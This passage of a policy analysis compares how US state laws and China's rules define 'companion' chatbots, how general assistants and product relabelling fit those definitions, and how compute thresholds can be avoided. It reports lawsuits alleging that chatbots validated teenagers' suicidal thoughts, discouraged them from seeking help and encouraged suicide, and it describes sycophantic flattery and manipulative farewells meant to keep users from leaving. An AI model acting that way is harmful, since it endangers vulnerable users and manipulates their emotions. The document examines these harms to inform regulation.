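Some of the deaths that prompted companion laws involved companion products, but others involved assistants that people also use for homework and shopping lists.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after a long romantic exchange with a chatbot on Character.AI. When the company was sued over his death, it argued that the First Amendment protected it, but the judge let the case proceed as a product liability claim. The case has since settled, according to *SB 1119* (2026), a California legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so the court never decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

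Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user in California, died in April 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him advice on methods. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Gemini user in Florida, died in October 2025. His father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that Gemini drew his son into a romantic delusion and encouraged his suicide.

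The California analysis lists eight cases since 2023 in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to self-harm or violence by a teenager or young adult. Six involve ChatGPT and two Character.AI. ChatGPT has far more users, so the count doesn't show that it is more dangerous. In some of the cases it also seems to have served as a tool rather than a companion, as when a Finnish student used it to help draft a manifesto before stabbing three girls. Still, a law limited to dedicated companion apps would not have covered the chatbots in the Raine and Gavalas cases.

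California's 2025 law, SB 243, very probably covers general assistants, but New York's 2025 law may not. A second New York law will cover them from 1 January 2027, although its restrictions protect only minors and people whose age the operator hasn't checked.

### "Only" and "primarily"

Both 2025 laws define a companion and exclude certain products. California excludes bots "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, or technical assistance. New York excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance.

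Fraser and colleagues argue that this small difference could determine whether the laws apply to ChatGPT. People don't use ChatGPT only for productivity or technical help, so California's exclusion doesn't cover it. New York's might, since OpenAI could say that ChatGPT is mainly a work and research tool.

California's wording depends on how people use a product, while New York's depends on what its maker intended and advertised. If even a small share of ChatGPT conversations were personal, people would not be using it "only" for the purposes California lists. Those conversations would be much weaker evidence against a claim about ChatGPT's primary purpose, which is what matters in New York.

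Fraser and colleagues want New York's ambiguous law to be read as covering ChatGPT, for two reasons. The first is that OpenAI increasingly promotes ChatGPT as a companion, which is directly relevant to the words "designed and marketed". The second is that many of the most dramatic cases of harm involved general-purpose chatbots. The second reason is a good argument for a legislature writing a new law, but it is of little use to a court interpreting the existing one.

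A product that falls outside the exclusions counts as a companion only if it also meets the main definition. California's definition is easy for a fluent assistant with memory to meet. New York's also requires the assistant to ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a personal dialogue, so a general assistant could fall outside the 2025 law even if the exclusion didn't apply.

Supporters and opponents of regulation largely agree that California's SB 243 covers general assistants. The Assembly committee's analysis states that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots", because many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic. TechNet, an industry group that opposed the bill the committee was analysing, complained that SB 243's definition "scopes in general-purpose AI systems". When Governor Newsom signed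 SB 243, CalMatters (2025) gave ChatGPT as its example of a chatbot that would need the new safeguards. None of these sources binds a court, but an operator that ignored SB 243 because its assistant was "general-purpose" would be taking a considerable risk.

### The same assistant with different settings

A 17-year-old might use a general assistant mostly for chemistry homework but sometimes mention that he has fallen out with his friends. At first its memory is off, so each conversation starts from nothing. He then turns memory on. Later he chooses a persona from a menu, and the assistant begins to talk like a close friend and ask how he is feeling.

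The persona is plausible. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced ChatGPT personalities that could "act like a friend", according to *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), a press release from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office.

| Setting | California SB 243 | New York's 2025 law | New York's 2026 law |
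|---|---|---|---|
| Memory off | Probably covered, because the product can still sustain a relationship | Probably not covered, because it retains nothing from earlier sessions | Covered; limits on flattery and simulated emotion apply |
| Memory on | Very probably covered | Depends on whether it also asks emotional questions and sustains a personal dialogue | Covered; it can't use personal information from earlier sessions |
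| Friend persona | Covered | Probably covered, unless the exclusion applies | Covered; the operator can't offer him this persona |

These answers are interpretations, and the first one for California is the least certain. SB 243 covers a system "capable" of meeting social needs, but it doesn't specify whether the "system" is the product the company sells or the assistant as one person has configured it. If it is the product, turning memory off for one person doesn't affect whether the law applies. If it is the configured assistant, the operator has a better argument that, with memory off, it can't sustain a relationship.

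The persona also raises a problem for New York's 2025 law, which covers systems "designed to simulate" a relationship. An operator that offers a friend persona on a menu has designed such a system. But if the boy himself tells the assistant to act like his best friend, the operator can argue that it designed only a flexible assistant, even though the conversations might be identical.

Under a compute threshold, none of these settings would matter, because they don't change the model's training.

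A user's settings seem a poor basis for deciding whether a law covers a product. The boy could tell the assistant he wanted to die while its memory was off, and he would still need a crisis referral. Settings are a better basis for deciding which particular duties apply. Rules about what an assistant may remember need to apply only when its memory is on, and a rule against simulated friendship only when the assistant simulates friendship.

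California's newer law, SB 1119, partly works this way. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026 as Adam's Law, named after Raine, and its main duties start on 1 July 2027. The text published by CalMatters (2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it covers the same assistants, but it sets separate rules for memory. For children, memory must be off by default, and only a parent can turn it on. For users aged 16 or 17, an operator can provide memory by default if it has effective guardrails to prevent memory from weakening its child safety measures.

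### New York bans features instead

New York's *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes further. It applies to any "covered AI companion", which it defines as any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" to users. The definition includes, but isn't limited to, the companions covered by the 2025 law, and it doesn't require memory, emotion or a relationship. ChatGPT and Gemini clearly meet it.

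The relationship appears instead in the list of twelve "unsafe" features that operators can't provide to minors:

| Kind of feature | What the law prohibits for minors |
|---|---|
| Simulated humanity | Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or feels human emotions; deceiving minors about its mechanical and non-sentient nature |
| Simulated relationship | Claiming or implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure; presenting outputs as personal opinions or emotional appeals; flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions or content about the user's emotions |
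| Memory | Using health, wellbeing or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session |
| Harmful content | Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; sexually explicit material |
| Engagement | Outputs that put keeping the user engaged ahead of safety guardrails |
| Later additions | Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, as the attorney general identifies them by regulation |

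The last item gives the attorney general considerable power to extend the law. The bill's sponsors wrote it in partnership with Attorney General Letitia James, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill.

An operator can provide these features to adults only after using an approved method to determine that they aren't minors. It can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are 18. It must offer more than one method of checking age, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Immediately after the check, it must delete the information it collected, unless another law requires otherwise. In effect, an adult who declines the check gets the restricted version meant for children. An operator that gave everyone that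 version wouldn't need to check anyone's age.

The law excludes chatbots for customer service, and for efficiency, research or technical help, but these exclusions are much narrower than those in the 2025 law. They apply only if the operator offers the chatbot "solely" for such a purpose and the chatbot is unable to respond on other topics. A general assistant couldn't qualify, however its maker marketed it. The law also excludes systems that businesses use internally.

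The language tutor discussed earlier would probably fall outside New York's 2025 law but under this one, because it can hold an open conversation. If the learner were a minor, the tutor could probably still remember which verbs she got wrong. But it might be unlawful for the tutor to ask about an exam she had been worrying about, because that would use a personal matter from an earlier session. Even presenting itself as her teacher could imply a professional relationship or an authority role.

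### The trouble with memory

New York's memory rule restricts the use of personal information rather than its storage. It has some odd results, partly because the law doesn't define a session. If a girl mentions her parents' divorce, the assistant can refer to it eleven hours later in the same session, but not ten minutes later if she has closed the app and opened a new session.

The rule may also prevent helpful uses of memory. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may be unable to use the earlier conversation to warn the child. The same problem could arise if a teenager says on Monday that he wants to die and asks on Tuesday about the height of a bridge, because the rule contains no express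 exception that would let the assistant connect the two.

California avoided most of this problem by excluding any information necessary for the child's safety from its definition of persistent memory. New York's attorney general could perhaps soften the rule through regulations, but an exception in the statute would have been safer.

New York's two laws leave a second gap between them. The 2025 law requires operators of AI companions to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but it covers only systems that, among other things, ask unprompted emotional questions. The 2026 law bans those questions for minors and does not itself require referrals. A chatbot offered only to minors that complied fully with the 2026 law would therefore seem to fall outside the 2025 law. Its operator couldn't let it encourage suicide, but neither law would clearly require it to direct a suicidal child to a helpline.

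### What changes when the law regulates features

A law based on a product category applies its duties only to products classed as companions, so a company may avoid every duty by persuading a court that its assistant is a productivity tool. A law based on features can cover nearly every chatbot because it requires little of those without the regulated features. A coding assistant that never flatters users or discusses their feelings might need few changes.

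This works well for features that an operator can switch off, such as memory or a menu of personas. It is harder to apply to flattery, because flattery is a tendency of the language model that training can reduce but probably not eliminate. The law covers design features that produce the prohibited outputs "at any point" during an interaction, and Brinsa reports the Future of Privacy Forum's concern that one unexpected reply might violate it.

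If an assistant flatters minors in one reply out of 10,000 and sends a million replies a day to minors in New York, it sends them 100 flattering replies a day. If every one counted as a separate violation, the operator could face $2.5 million a day at the maximum civil penalty of $25,000 per violation. A court might not count them that way, and the attorney general would probably pursue worse cases first. But the text contains no defence for an operator that took reasonable care.

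California's SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures" to prevent a similar list of behaviours, including simulated romantic interest, excessive praise and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. It also requires risk assessments and independent audits. This gives operators a clearer way to comply, but a company could document a careful process while its chatbot still engages in these behaviours.

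New York's approach still relies on vague definitions, but the disputes shift from whether a product is a companion to whether individual sentences are allowed. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot telling a child that it is proud of them for sharing something, which could be encouragement or illegal flattery. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse reports that Justine Gluck, an analyst at the forum, told the privacy association IAPP that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

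### Should the scope be broad or narrow?

The main argument for broad coverage is that people in distress talk to whatever assistant they already have. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the New York law, said legislators had to prevent deaths like Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. A law meant to prevent such deaths has to cover ChatGPT, which Raine used. Broad coverage also avoids giving a popular assistant lighter duties than a small companion app that behaves the same way.

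Critics reply that such laws also cover many products that have little to do with companionship. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025) warned that SB 243 might cover shopping assistants that remember preferences, banks' financial wellness bots and "study buddy" chatbots that encourage students to keep going. A shop's bot that only handles returns should be exempt, but it may lose that exemption if the shop lets it chat more freely, because people may then no longer use it "only" for customer service.

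People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. If 10,000 users each proved one injury, the minimum damages would be $10 million. They would have to show actual injury, though, and finding a shopping bot friendly wouldn't be enough.

The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* similarly objected that an earlier version of New York's bill covered tutoring tools, accessibility apps and coding assistants that posed none of the harms associated with companions. That claim is too strong for tutoring tools, since a lonely student can become attached to one, but the objection to applying every companion duty to every chatbot is fair. The bill's first draft called the regulated product an "advanced chatbot". The final text calls it a "covered AI companion", which is more misleading because the definition still includes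 general assistants.

The effect of a broad definition depends heavily on the duties attached to it. A crisis protocol is as appropriate for ChatGPT as for Character.AI, but SB 1119's time limits are harder to justify for a general assistant. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the default can't change unless a parent's account is linked. A 17-year-old working on a history essay for an afternoon could reach the limit without saying anything personal. TechNet objected that such rules treat a productivity assistant used for schoolwork like a product designed for companionship.

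Newsom's veto of an earlier bill, AB 1064, in October 2025 shows how much the form of a duty can matter. The bill would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. Newsom called such interactions abhorrent but wrote that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. His concern was reasonable, because it is hard to prove that a large language model could never produce a harmful reply. A company might have had to bar all minors from a general assistant, even if thousands of them used it for help with algebra, because it could conceivably produce such a reply.

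Less than a year later, Newsom signed SB 1119. Its sponsors describe its list of prohibited outputs as building on AB 1064, according to *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. The law covers general assistants and many of the same harms, but it requires companies to take reasonable measures against those harms instead of barring any product capable of causing them, as AB 1064 would have. This suggests that the objection to AB 1064 was more about the restrictions it placed on covered products than about which products it covered.

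### What the large providers treat as covered

OpenAI has publicly treated California's companion legislation as applying to ChatGPT. In a letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1119, OpenAI (2026) presented ChatGPT for Teens, the version it automatically gives to users it identifies as 13 to 17, as an example of the bill's protections in practice. Its rules for that version prohibit ChatGPT from engaging romantically with users, encouraging emotional dependence, or claiming to be human or sentient. OpenAI never calls ChatGPT a companion chatbot in the letter, but it would have little reason to discuss ChatGPT in such detail if it thought the bill didn't apply.

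OpenAI also defended memory as a way to apply safeguards consistently and recognize concerning patterns. This is plausible, but the letter gives no data to support it. Three days later, O'Leary (2026) wrote in a public statement, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, that in any given week almost 90% of ChatGPT's teenage users use it to learn, look things up, build skills or get work done. That is a good reason not to cut teenagers off from ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how many of the same teenagers also use it for comfort.

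The Assembly committee's analysis reports similar steps by Google, which strengthened its content policies for teenage Gemini users, and Meta, which introduced parental controls and time limits for its chatbots. Companies can take such steps without accepting that a companion law covers them. But both companies belong to Tech:NYC, which objected that New York's new law could force companies to restrict tutoring, homework and coding tools, an objection that makes sense only if the law covers general assistants.

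## How can a company keep its product outside the definition?

Suppose a startup sells an app with a single character, a devoted friend who pleads with users not to leave. The startup could escape a companion law by removing the pleading, which would make users better off, whatever its motive. It could also move the same character into a photo-sharing app that the law exempts, and users would have the same conversations as before. Legislators should welcome the first kind of avoidance because it removes a harm, but they need to prevent the second, which changes only the product's legal label.

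### Changing the features or the advertising

New York's 2025 law and Oregon's law cover a chatbot only if it has memory, asks unprompted emotional questions and sustains a personal dialogue. The startup could avoid both definitions by removing the unprompted questions. That might help some users, but it would leave in place features with better evidence of an effect. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth increased attachment much more than memory did, and neither law lists warmth. The startup could also keep some of its manipulative farewells, such as "I want to tell you one more thing", because they aren't questions about the user's emotions.

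This is harder under the 2026 text of the GUARD Act, which covers a product that has any one of the listed behaviours, so the startup would have to remove them all. Under the social-capability definitions in California and Washington, the startup would have to make the character unable to sustain a relationship. Removing memory from the whole product might be enough, even if users stayed just as attached to the character.

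The startup could instead rename its friend a "focus coach" and advertise it to people who want to organize their week. It would then avoid intent-based definitions and qualify for exclusions that depend on marketing, such as New York's 2025 exclusion for efficiency tools, without having to change the conversations. But an app that never mentions companionship will find it harder to attract lonely customers. Some such labels are also honest. The wellness app Flourish, for example, let users say goodbye without manipulating them.

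In Idaho, charging for the product may be an even simpler way to avoid the definition. The state's *Conversational AI Safety Act* exempts services accessible only to people who have "a commercial agreement, enterprise contract, or similar business arrangement" with the operator. The drafters presumably meant corporate customers, but a monthly subscription is also a commercial agreement, so on a literal reading the startup could avoid the law by putting everything behind a paywall. The Colorado Department of Law's proposed rules would prevent this by defining "accessible to the general public" to include paid subscriptions.

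### Putting the chatbot inside another service

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. Each closely resembled the bill Oregon had just passed, but all except Georgia's added an exclusion for chatbots built into another service. The bills also restricted who could sue, and some left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general.

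Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing on 18 March. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exclusions or the company's part in the bills. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, described a familiar tactic in which lobbyists supply whole bills and use proxy groups to make them appear to have local support. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance worried that legislators would think they had fixed the problem while children remained unprotected.

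Koustubh Bagchi is vice president of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI. Bagchi had not seen any model bill, and said Google worked with lawmakers provision by provision and was "consistent on what they want to see". That approach could also explain why the six bills are similar. The shared wording is good evidence that someone coordinated the bills, but it doesn't show who wrote the exclusion.

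NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that the technology industry had contributed heavily to many state bills, and that some of the resulting laws exempt most of the popular chatbots. In Colorado, Representative Sean Camacho said the sponsors had worked with technology companies on a bill the companies could reasonably implement, according to KSJD's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps* (2026). Legislators do need to know what companies can build, but it becomes a problem when companies also help decide which of their own products the law covers.

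Five of the six states, all except Arizona, had enacted chatbot laws by September. The exclusion survived intact in at least two of them.

| Text | Chatbot inside another service | Chatbot for a narrow topic |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, as enacted | Exempt, if the larger service is not itself a conversational AI service | Exempt |
| Nebraska, as enacted | The same | Exempt |
| Colorado, House version of April 2026 | Not exempt | Exempt only if it can't produce sexually explicit content or maintain a dialogue about self-harm |
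| Colorado, Senate committee amendment of May 2026 | Exempt only if not designed for companionship or emotional dependence, and not part of a social media platform | The same as the House version |

The Nebraska Legislature put a chatbot act into a bill on agricultural data, *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which the governor approved on 14 April. Transformer had expected a similar Nebraska bill to die in committee.

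Both enacted texts exempt a feature within another application "that is not" a conversational AI service. Those words could describe either the feature or the application. If they described the feature, the exemption would have no effect, because a feature that isn't a conversational AI service is already outside the law. They therefore probably describe the application, which would exempt an assistant inside Instagram or Gmail but not the stand-alone ChatGPT app.

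On that reading, this exclusion alone wouldn't exempt most popular chatbots, as NPR's description of some laws suggests. But Idaho and Nebraska also exempt voice-activated assistants for consumer electronic devices, and Google could argue that this includes Gemini on a phone.

The embedded-service exclusion could let a company avoid the definition by changing how it labels its product. A fifteen-year-old who confides in an assistant inside a social media app may have the same conversation she would have in a companion app, and she probably already spends hours in the social media app. A companion startup might add a diary and a mood tracker, then call its chatbot a feature of the journal. It could argue that the exclusion applies, though a court could decide that the app still "primarily" simulates conversation.

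Colorado's version is much better because it denies the exemption to embedded companions and to chatbots in social media. But its drafting is clumsy, because it also denies the exemption to any "conversational artificial intelligence service", the term it is supposed to help define. The enacted wording may differ, because the Senate passed four more amendments on 8 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Murray reports in *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* that some advocates of tight regulation thought the final bill didn't go far enough.

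The laws differ despite the companies' involvement. Of the twelve, only Hawaii's has no exceptions for business or narrow-purpose chatbots, according to Tobey and colleagues.

### Letting someone else make the companion

Character.AI lets users create the characters they talk to. The operator of such a product can say that it designed only a tool and that its users designed the friend or girlfriend, though this distinction makes the characters no safer for the people talking to them. The argument works best against laws with the words "designed to simulate", such as New York's and Oregon's. It is weaker under a social-capability definition, because a platform full of affectionate characters can plainly sustain relationships, no matter who wrote the characters.

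A developer can also let another company build the companion on its model. Nebraska's act protects model developers from liability for some violations by systems that third-party operators build. This is fairly reasonable, since the operator usually controls the persona and memory and is better placed to add a crisis protocol. But if every company in the chain can blame another, the user may have no company to hold responsible. In Colorado, the Senate committee's amendment covers both companies that develop a chatbot and make it public and those that only offer one to consumers. The proposed rules also treat licensing to a third party as making a service publicly available. They count an interaction as continuous across several chatbot profiles, so an operator couldn't reset the timer for reminders by sending the user to a new character.

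The hardest case is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters for anyone to download. An 8-billion-parameter model, stored at half a byte per parameter, takes about four gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. A man who downloads one and writes his own instructions for a simulated wife has a companion that no company operates. No companion law covers this case, whatever its definition, because the duties fall on a company that offers the service. A company that sold him the finished program would still be offering a chatbot, but it couldn't detect a crisis on his laptop or stop him from removing the safeguards.

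### Keeping out children, or a whole state

Barring minors can free a company from most of a law's duties, even though the product itself stays the same. California's new requirements, which include risk assessments and age assurance, apply to companion chatbots available to children, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. Keeping children out prevents both the harm and any benefit the product would bring them, but asking users to tick a box confirming they are 18 probably won't keep children out.

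Some laws make it easy for an operator to avoid learning that a user is a minor. Nebraska's special protections for minors apply only to a "minor account holder", and only if the operator knows or is reasonably certain that the person is under 18. An operator could let people chat without an account and owe a fourteen-year-old only the duties it owes everyone. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which advocates for AI safeguards, told Transformer that provisions like these were a "technical loophole". The Chamber of Progress objected to such provisions on privacy grounds, arguing that Hawaii's, which used the same standard of knowledge as Nebraska's, could force companies to verify ages or collect excessive data about how people behave. Colorado requires operators to estimate the ages of users as well as account holders, accepting some loss of privacy.

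A company can also leave a state. The Future of Privacy Forum found that definitions vary widely, so a small operator might withdraw from one state rather than work out whether its law applies. Companies have also withdrawn products in China. Withdrawal prevents the product from doing new harm in that market, except to people who evade the block, but attached users lose it overnight. A legislature that only wanted a crisis protocol may regret such a crude remedy.

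### Ways round a compute threshold

Developers can avoid a compute threshold too, quite apart from efficiency gains that bring capable models below it without anyone trying. One way is distillation. Suppose a company uses a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP to write a trillion tokens of examples, then includes them in the 15 trillion tokens it uses to train a model with 70 billion parameters:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

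This is below both the European and the American thresholds. Writing the examples also takes computation, about 10^24 FLOP if the large model uses 500 billion parameters for each token. A recital in the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage before its articles, counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, so the European total would be 7.3 × 10^24, still below 10^25. The recital doesn't mention the computation that trained the large model.

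This lowers the number, but it removes the harm only if the small model didn't retain the dangerous abilities. A small model that writes good emails may or may not be able to help with a pathogen, and finding out would require a capability test.

A company can also start from another developer's base model. The European guidelines would make the company responsible as a developer if its modification used more than a third of the base model's training compute. If the base model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company could add almost 10^25 and stay under that limit, though this is nearly enough to reach the systemic-risk threshold by itself. The original developer keeps its duties for the base model, but it assessed that model before the changes and may never see the modified one.

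Finally, a company can use extra computation when the model answers instead of during training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about a hundred times as many, and the answer may be much better. None of this computation counts towards the thresholds, but the company has to pay for it with every answer.

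### Which is easier to game, and which is easier to police?

Relational triggers, as legislatures have written them so far, are easier to get around than compute thresholds. Renaming a companion or moving it into another app takes little effort and can leave the product unchanged. Avoiding a compute threshold usually takes more work, because a company needs a large model to learn from, a suitable base model, or money for longer answers. However, much of the weakness of relational triggers comes from their exclusions, which a legislature could remove.

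Evidence about relationships is easier to collect than evidence about training compute. A regulator can open an account and talk to a chatbot for two weeks, but this won't reveal how much compute was used to train it. Outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong, as Nesov's for Claude may have been.

Compute is harder for outsiders to observe than a chatbot's relationships with its users, but easier to prove with access to the company's records. Once an inspector has the training records, there is little to dispute except how to count the compute. Lawyers could argue for years over whether a transcript in which a chatbot asks about someone's bad day shows a "sustained" relationship. Compute rules also have an advantage for open-weight models, since a regulator can impose duties on the developer before release, whereas under a companion law there may be no operator to regulate afterwards.

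### Closing the gaps

Legislatures can make exclusions depend on what a chatbot does. The April version of the Colorado General Assembly's bill exempted narrow-topic chatbots and voice assistants only if they couldn't produce sexually explicit content or maintain a dialogue about suicide or self-harm. To qualify, a company would have had to remove those abilities. Idaho and Nebraska require only that a narrow-topic chatbot was designed for its topic.

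These conditions are easy to weaken. A Colorado Senate committee replaced "maintain" with "encourage" in the condition for voice assistants. An assistant that discussed suicide with a user for an hour, without encouraging the subject, might then keep its exemption. The original condition was also flawed, because an exempt chatbot has no duty to refer anyone to a crisis service. A homework bot that changed the subject whenever a child mentioned suicide could qualify for the exemption, although it would be much better to give the child a helpline number.

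A general anti-avoidance clause would cover tricks the drafters hadn't thought of. American tax law has had one in statute since 2010. When it applies, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and has a substantial purpose other than tax. A companion law could similarly ignore a change in branding, packaging or corporate structure if users still get substantially the same product and the change has no substantial purpose except to avoid the law. Nebraska's act has no such clause. The clause would work against the startup that turns its companion into a "journal", but not against Meta or Google, which had good commercial reasons to put assistants in their apps long before these laws. To cover those companies, the legislature has to change the exclusion itself.

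Laws that use compute thresholds can address specific ways of avoiding them. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distilled model's computing costs exceeded $5 million. Such a clause is precise, but it doesn't address computation done when the model is used.

Regulators can fix definitions faster than legislatures can, although they can't delete an exclusion written into the statute. The Colorado Department of Law is writing rules to clarify the exemptions in the state's act. NetChoice, one of the industry groups taking part, argued that the act is mainly concerned with companion-style services and asked the department to exclude general-purpose productivity tools. That exclusion would remove much of what the statute's conversation-based definition covers.

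The department published a revised draft on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that several provisions still went beyond the statute. He asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The draft keeps the 1 January 2027 date, but the attorney general has said enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". A company that relies on a doubtful exclusion in good faith therefore probably faces little risk of enforcement at first.

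The burden of proof matters most in doubtful cases. American courts often require whoever claims an exception to prove it, as the Supreme Court did in *FTC v. Morton Salt* (1948), but an operator can reply that these exclusions are part of the definition, which the state has to prove. A legislature could settle this with one sentence assigning the burden. It could also borrow the EU's approach to models trained above a compute threshold and presume that any chatbot with memory and open-ended conversation is a companion unless its operator shows otherwise. The operator is better able to prove this because it has the design documents and usage data.

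A law could instead cover all chatbots, so that companies gain nothing by avoiding the companion label. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill from the privacy group and two partners, is designed to do this and to protect users of every age. This would defeat most of the relabelling described above. But a broader definition gives more companies a reason to ask for an exception. Idaho also started from a broad definition based on conversation, and then added nine exclusions.

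Courts have not yet shown how well any of this works. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, but none appears to have depended on whether a product met a companion law's definition. Sewell Setzer's family, for instance, could sue Character.AI under product liability law without showing that its chatbot was a "companion". Relabelling a product doesn't defeat that kind of claim, but the claim can be brought only after someone has been hurt.

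The first test of the definition may come in Oregon and Washington, which both allow private lawsuits. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026) suggests that these lawsuits could decide whether a customer service bot that remembers people counts as a companion. In Nebraska, only the attorney general can sue, and civil penalties are capped at $500,000 per operator. A company the size of Google may benefit less from avoiding those fines than from having the exclusion as a model for the next state's bill.

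## What happened when China made emotional interaction the trigger?

When China's rules on emotional AI took effect on 15 July 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which make the country's largest assistants, closed the features that most resembled companions. They did not argue that their products fell outside the rules' definition. Some users had less than two weeks' notice before they lost a character they had confided in for years.

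The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 27 December 2025. It issued the final text with four other authorities on 10 April 2026. Chinese policy discussions often cited the American lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, according to the Carnegie Endowment analysis *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026).

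### From "emotional interaction" to "sustained emotional interaction"

The draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) covered any product or service that simulates human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication styles, and interacts emotionally with people. It didn't exclude customer service, office software or education.

In February 2026, Singer and Sheehan asked whether the draft's emotional-interaction trigger covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The wording supported the wider reading, since nearly every public chatbot imitates human communication and most can respond emotionally when prompted. The draft also placed extra duties on "emotional companionship services", which it did not define, and this suggested that the basic category included more than companions. But Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC wanted to cover everything, because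 the draft required each user's separate consent before a company could train models on their conversations, and applying that rule to all chatbots would have seriously harmed Chinese developers.

They thought the regulator might target a type of behaviour instead of a product category, and leave the details to technical standards. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft such standards, had proposed a test with three criteria:

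- The system is actively recognizing the user's emotions.
- The results affect what it says.
- It has a "structured empathetic style".

A dialogue that met any two criteria would count as emotional interaction. The test is more precise than the draft, but it can give odd results. An office assistant that detected a user's irritation and shortened its answers would meet the first two criteria. A simulated girlfriend that recited affectionate lines without detecting the user's mood would meet only the third.

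The final text narrowed the scope from services that provide emotional interaction to those that provide *sustained* emotional interaction, including care, companionship and support. It excludes customer service, answering factual questions, work assistance, education and scientific research, but only if the service does not involve sustained emotional interaction. That condition appears in the full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), but Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) omits it.

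The rules wouldn't cover a service without sustained emotional interaction anyway, so the list mostly reassures companies. It doesn't exempt a work assistant that becomes someone's confidant, but New York's 2025 law may, because of how the assistant's maker designed and marketed it.

The final text therefore resolved the Carnegie question with a behaviour-based definition. It covers a general assistant if, and only if, the assistant provides sustained emotional interaction. It also dropped the undefined inner category of "emotional companionship services". Like the American statutes, however, it doesn't specify how long an interaction must last to be "sustained". Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the definitions and find it unclear which companies the rules regulate. They would separate the duties of direct and indirect providers.

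### What a covered operator has to do

| Duty | Final text | Change from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting distress and dependence | Identify safety risks to users promptly, and be able to warn of excessive dependence | The draft required operators to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence |
| Intervention | Calm users in extreme distress and encourage them to seek help; if life is at risk or a major financial loss is involved, offer assistance and contact a guardian or emergency contact | The draft required a human to take over when a user clearly raised suicide or self-harm |
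| Long use | Remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use | The draft's reminder told them to pause |
| Minors | No virtual relatives or partners; a guardian's consent for other covered services under age 14; a minor mode with time limits and parental controls | The draft allowed emotional companionship for minors if a guardian consented |
| Users' data | Let users copy and delete their conversations; get separate consent to train on sensitive personal information in them | The draft required deletion but not copying, and consent to train on any conversation |
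| Exit | Stop promptly when asked, without prolonging the conversation; give notice before closing a service | The draft's exit rule covered only "emotional companionship services" |
| Security assessment | Report to the provincial regulator at launch, after major changes, and at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users | The user numbers are the same |

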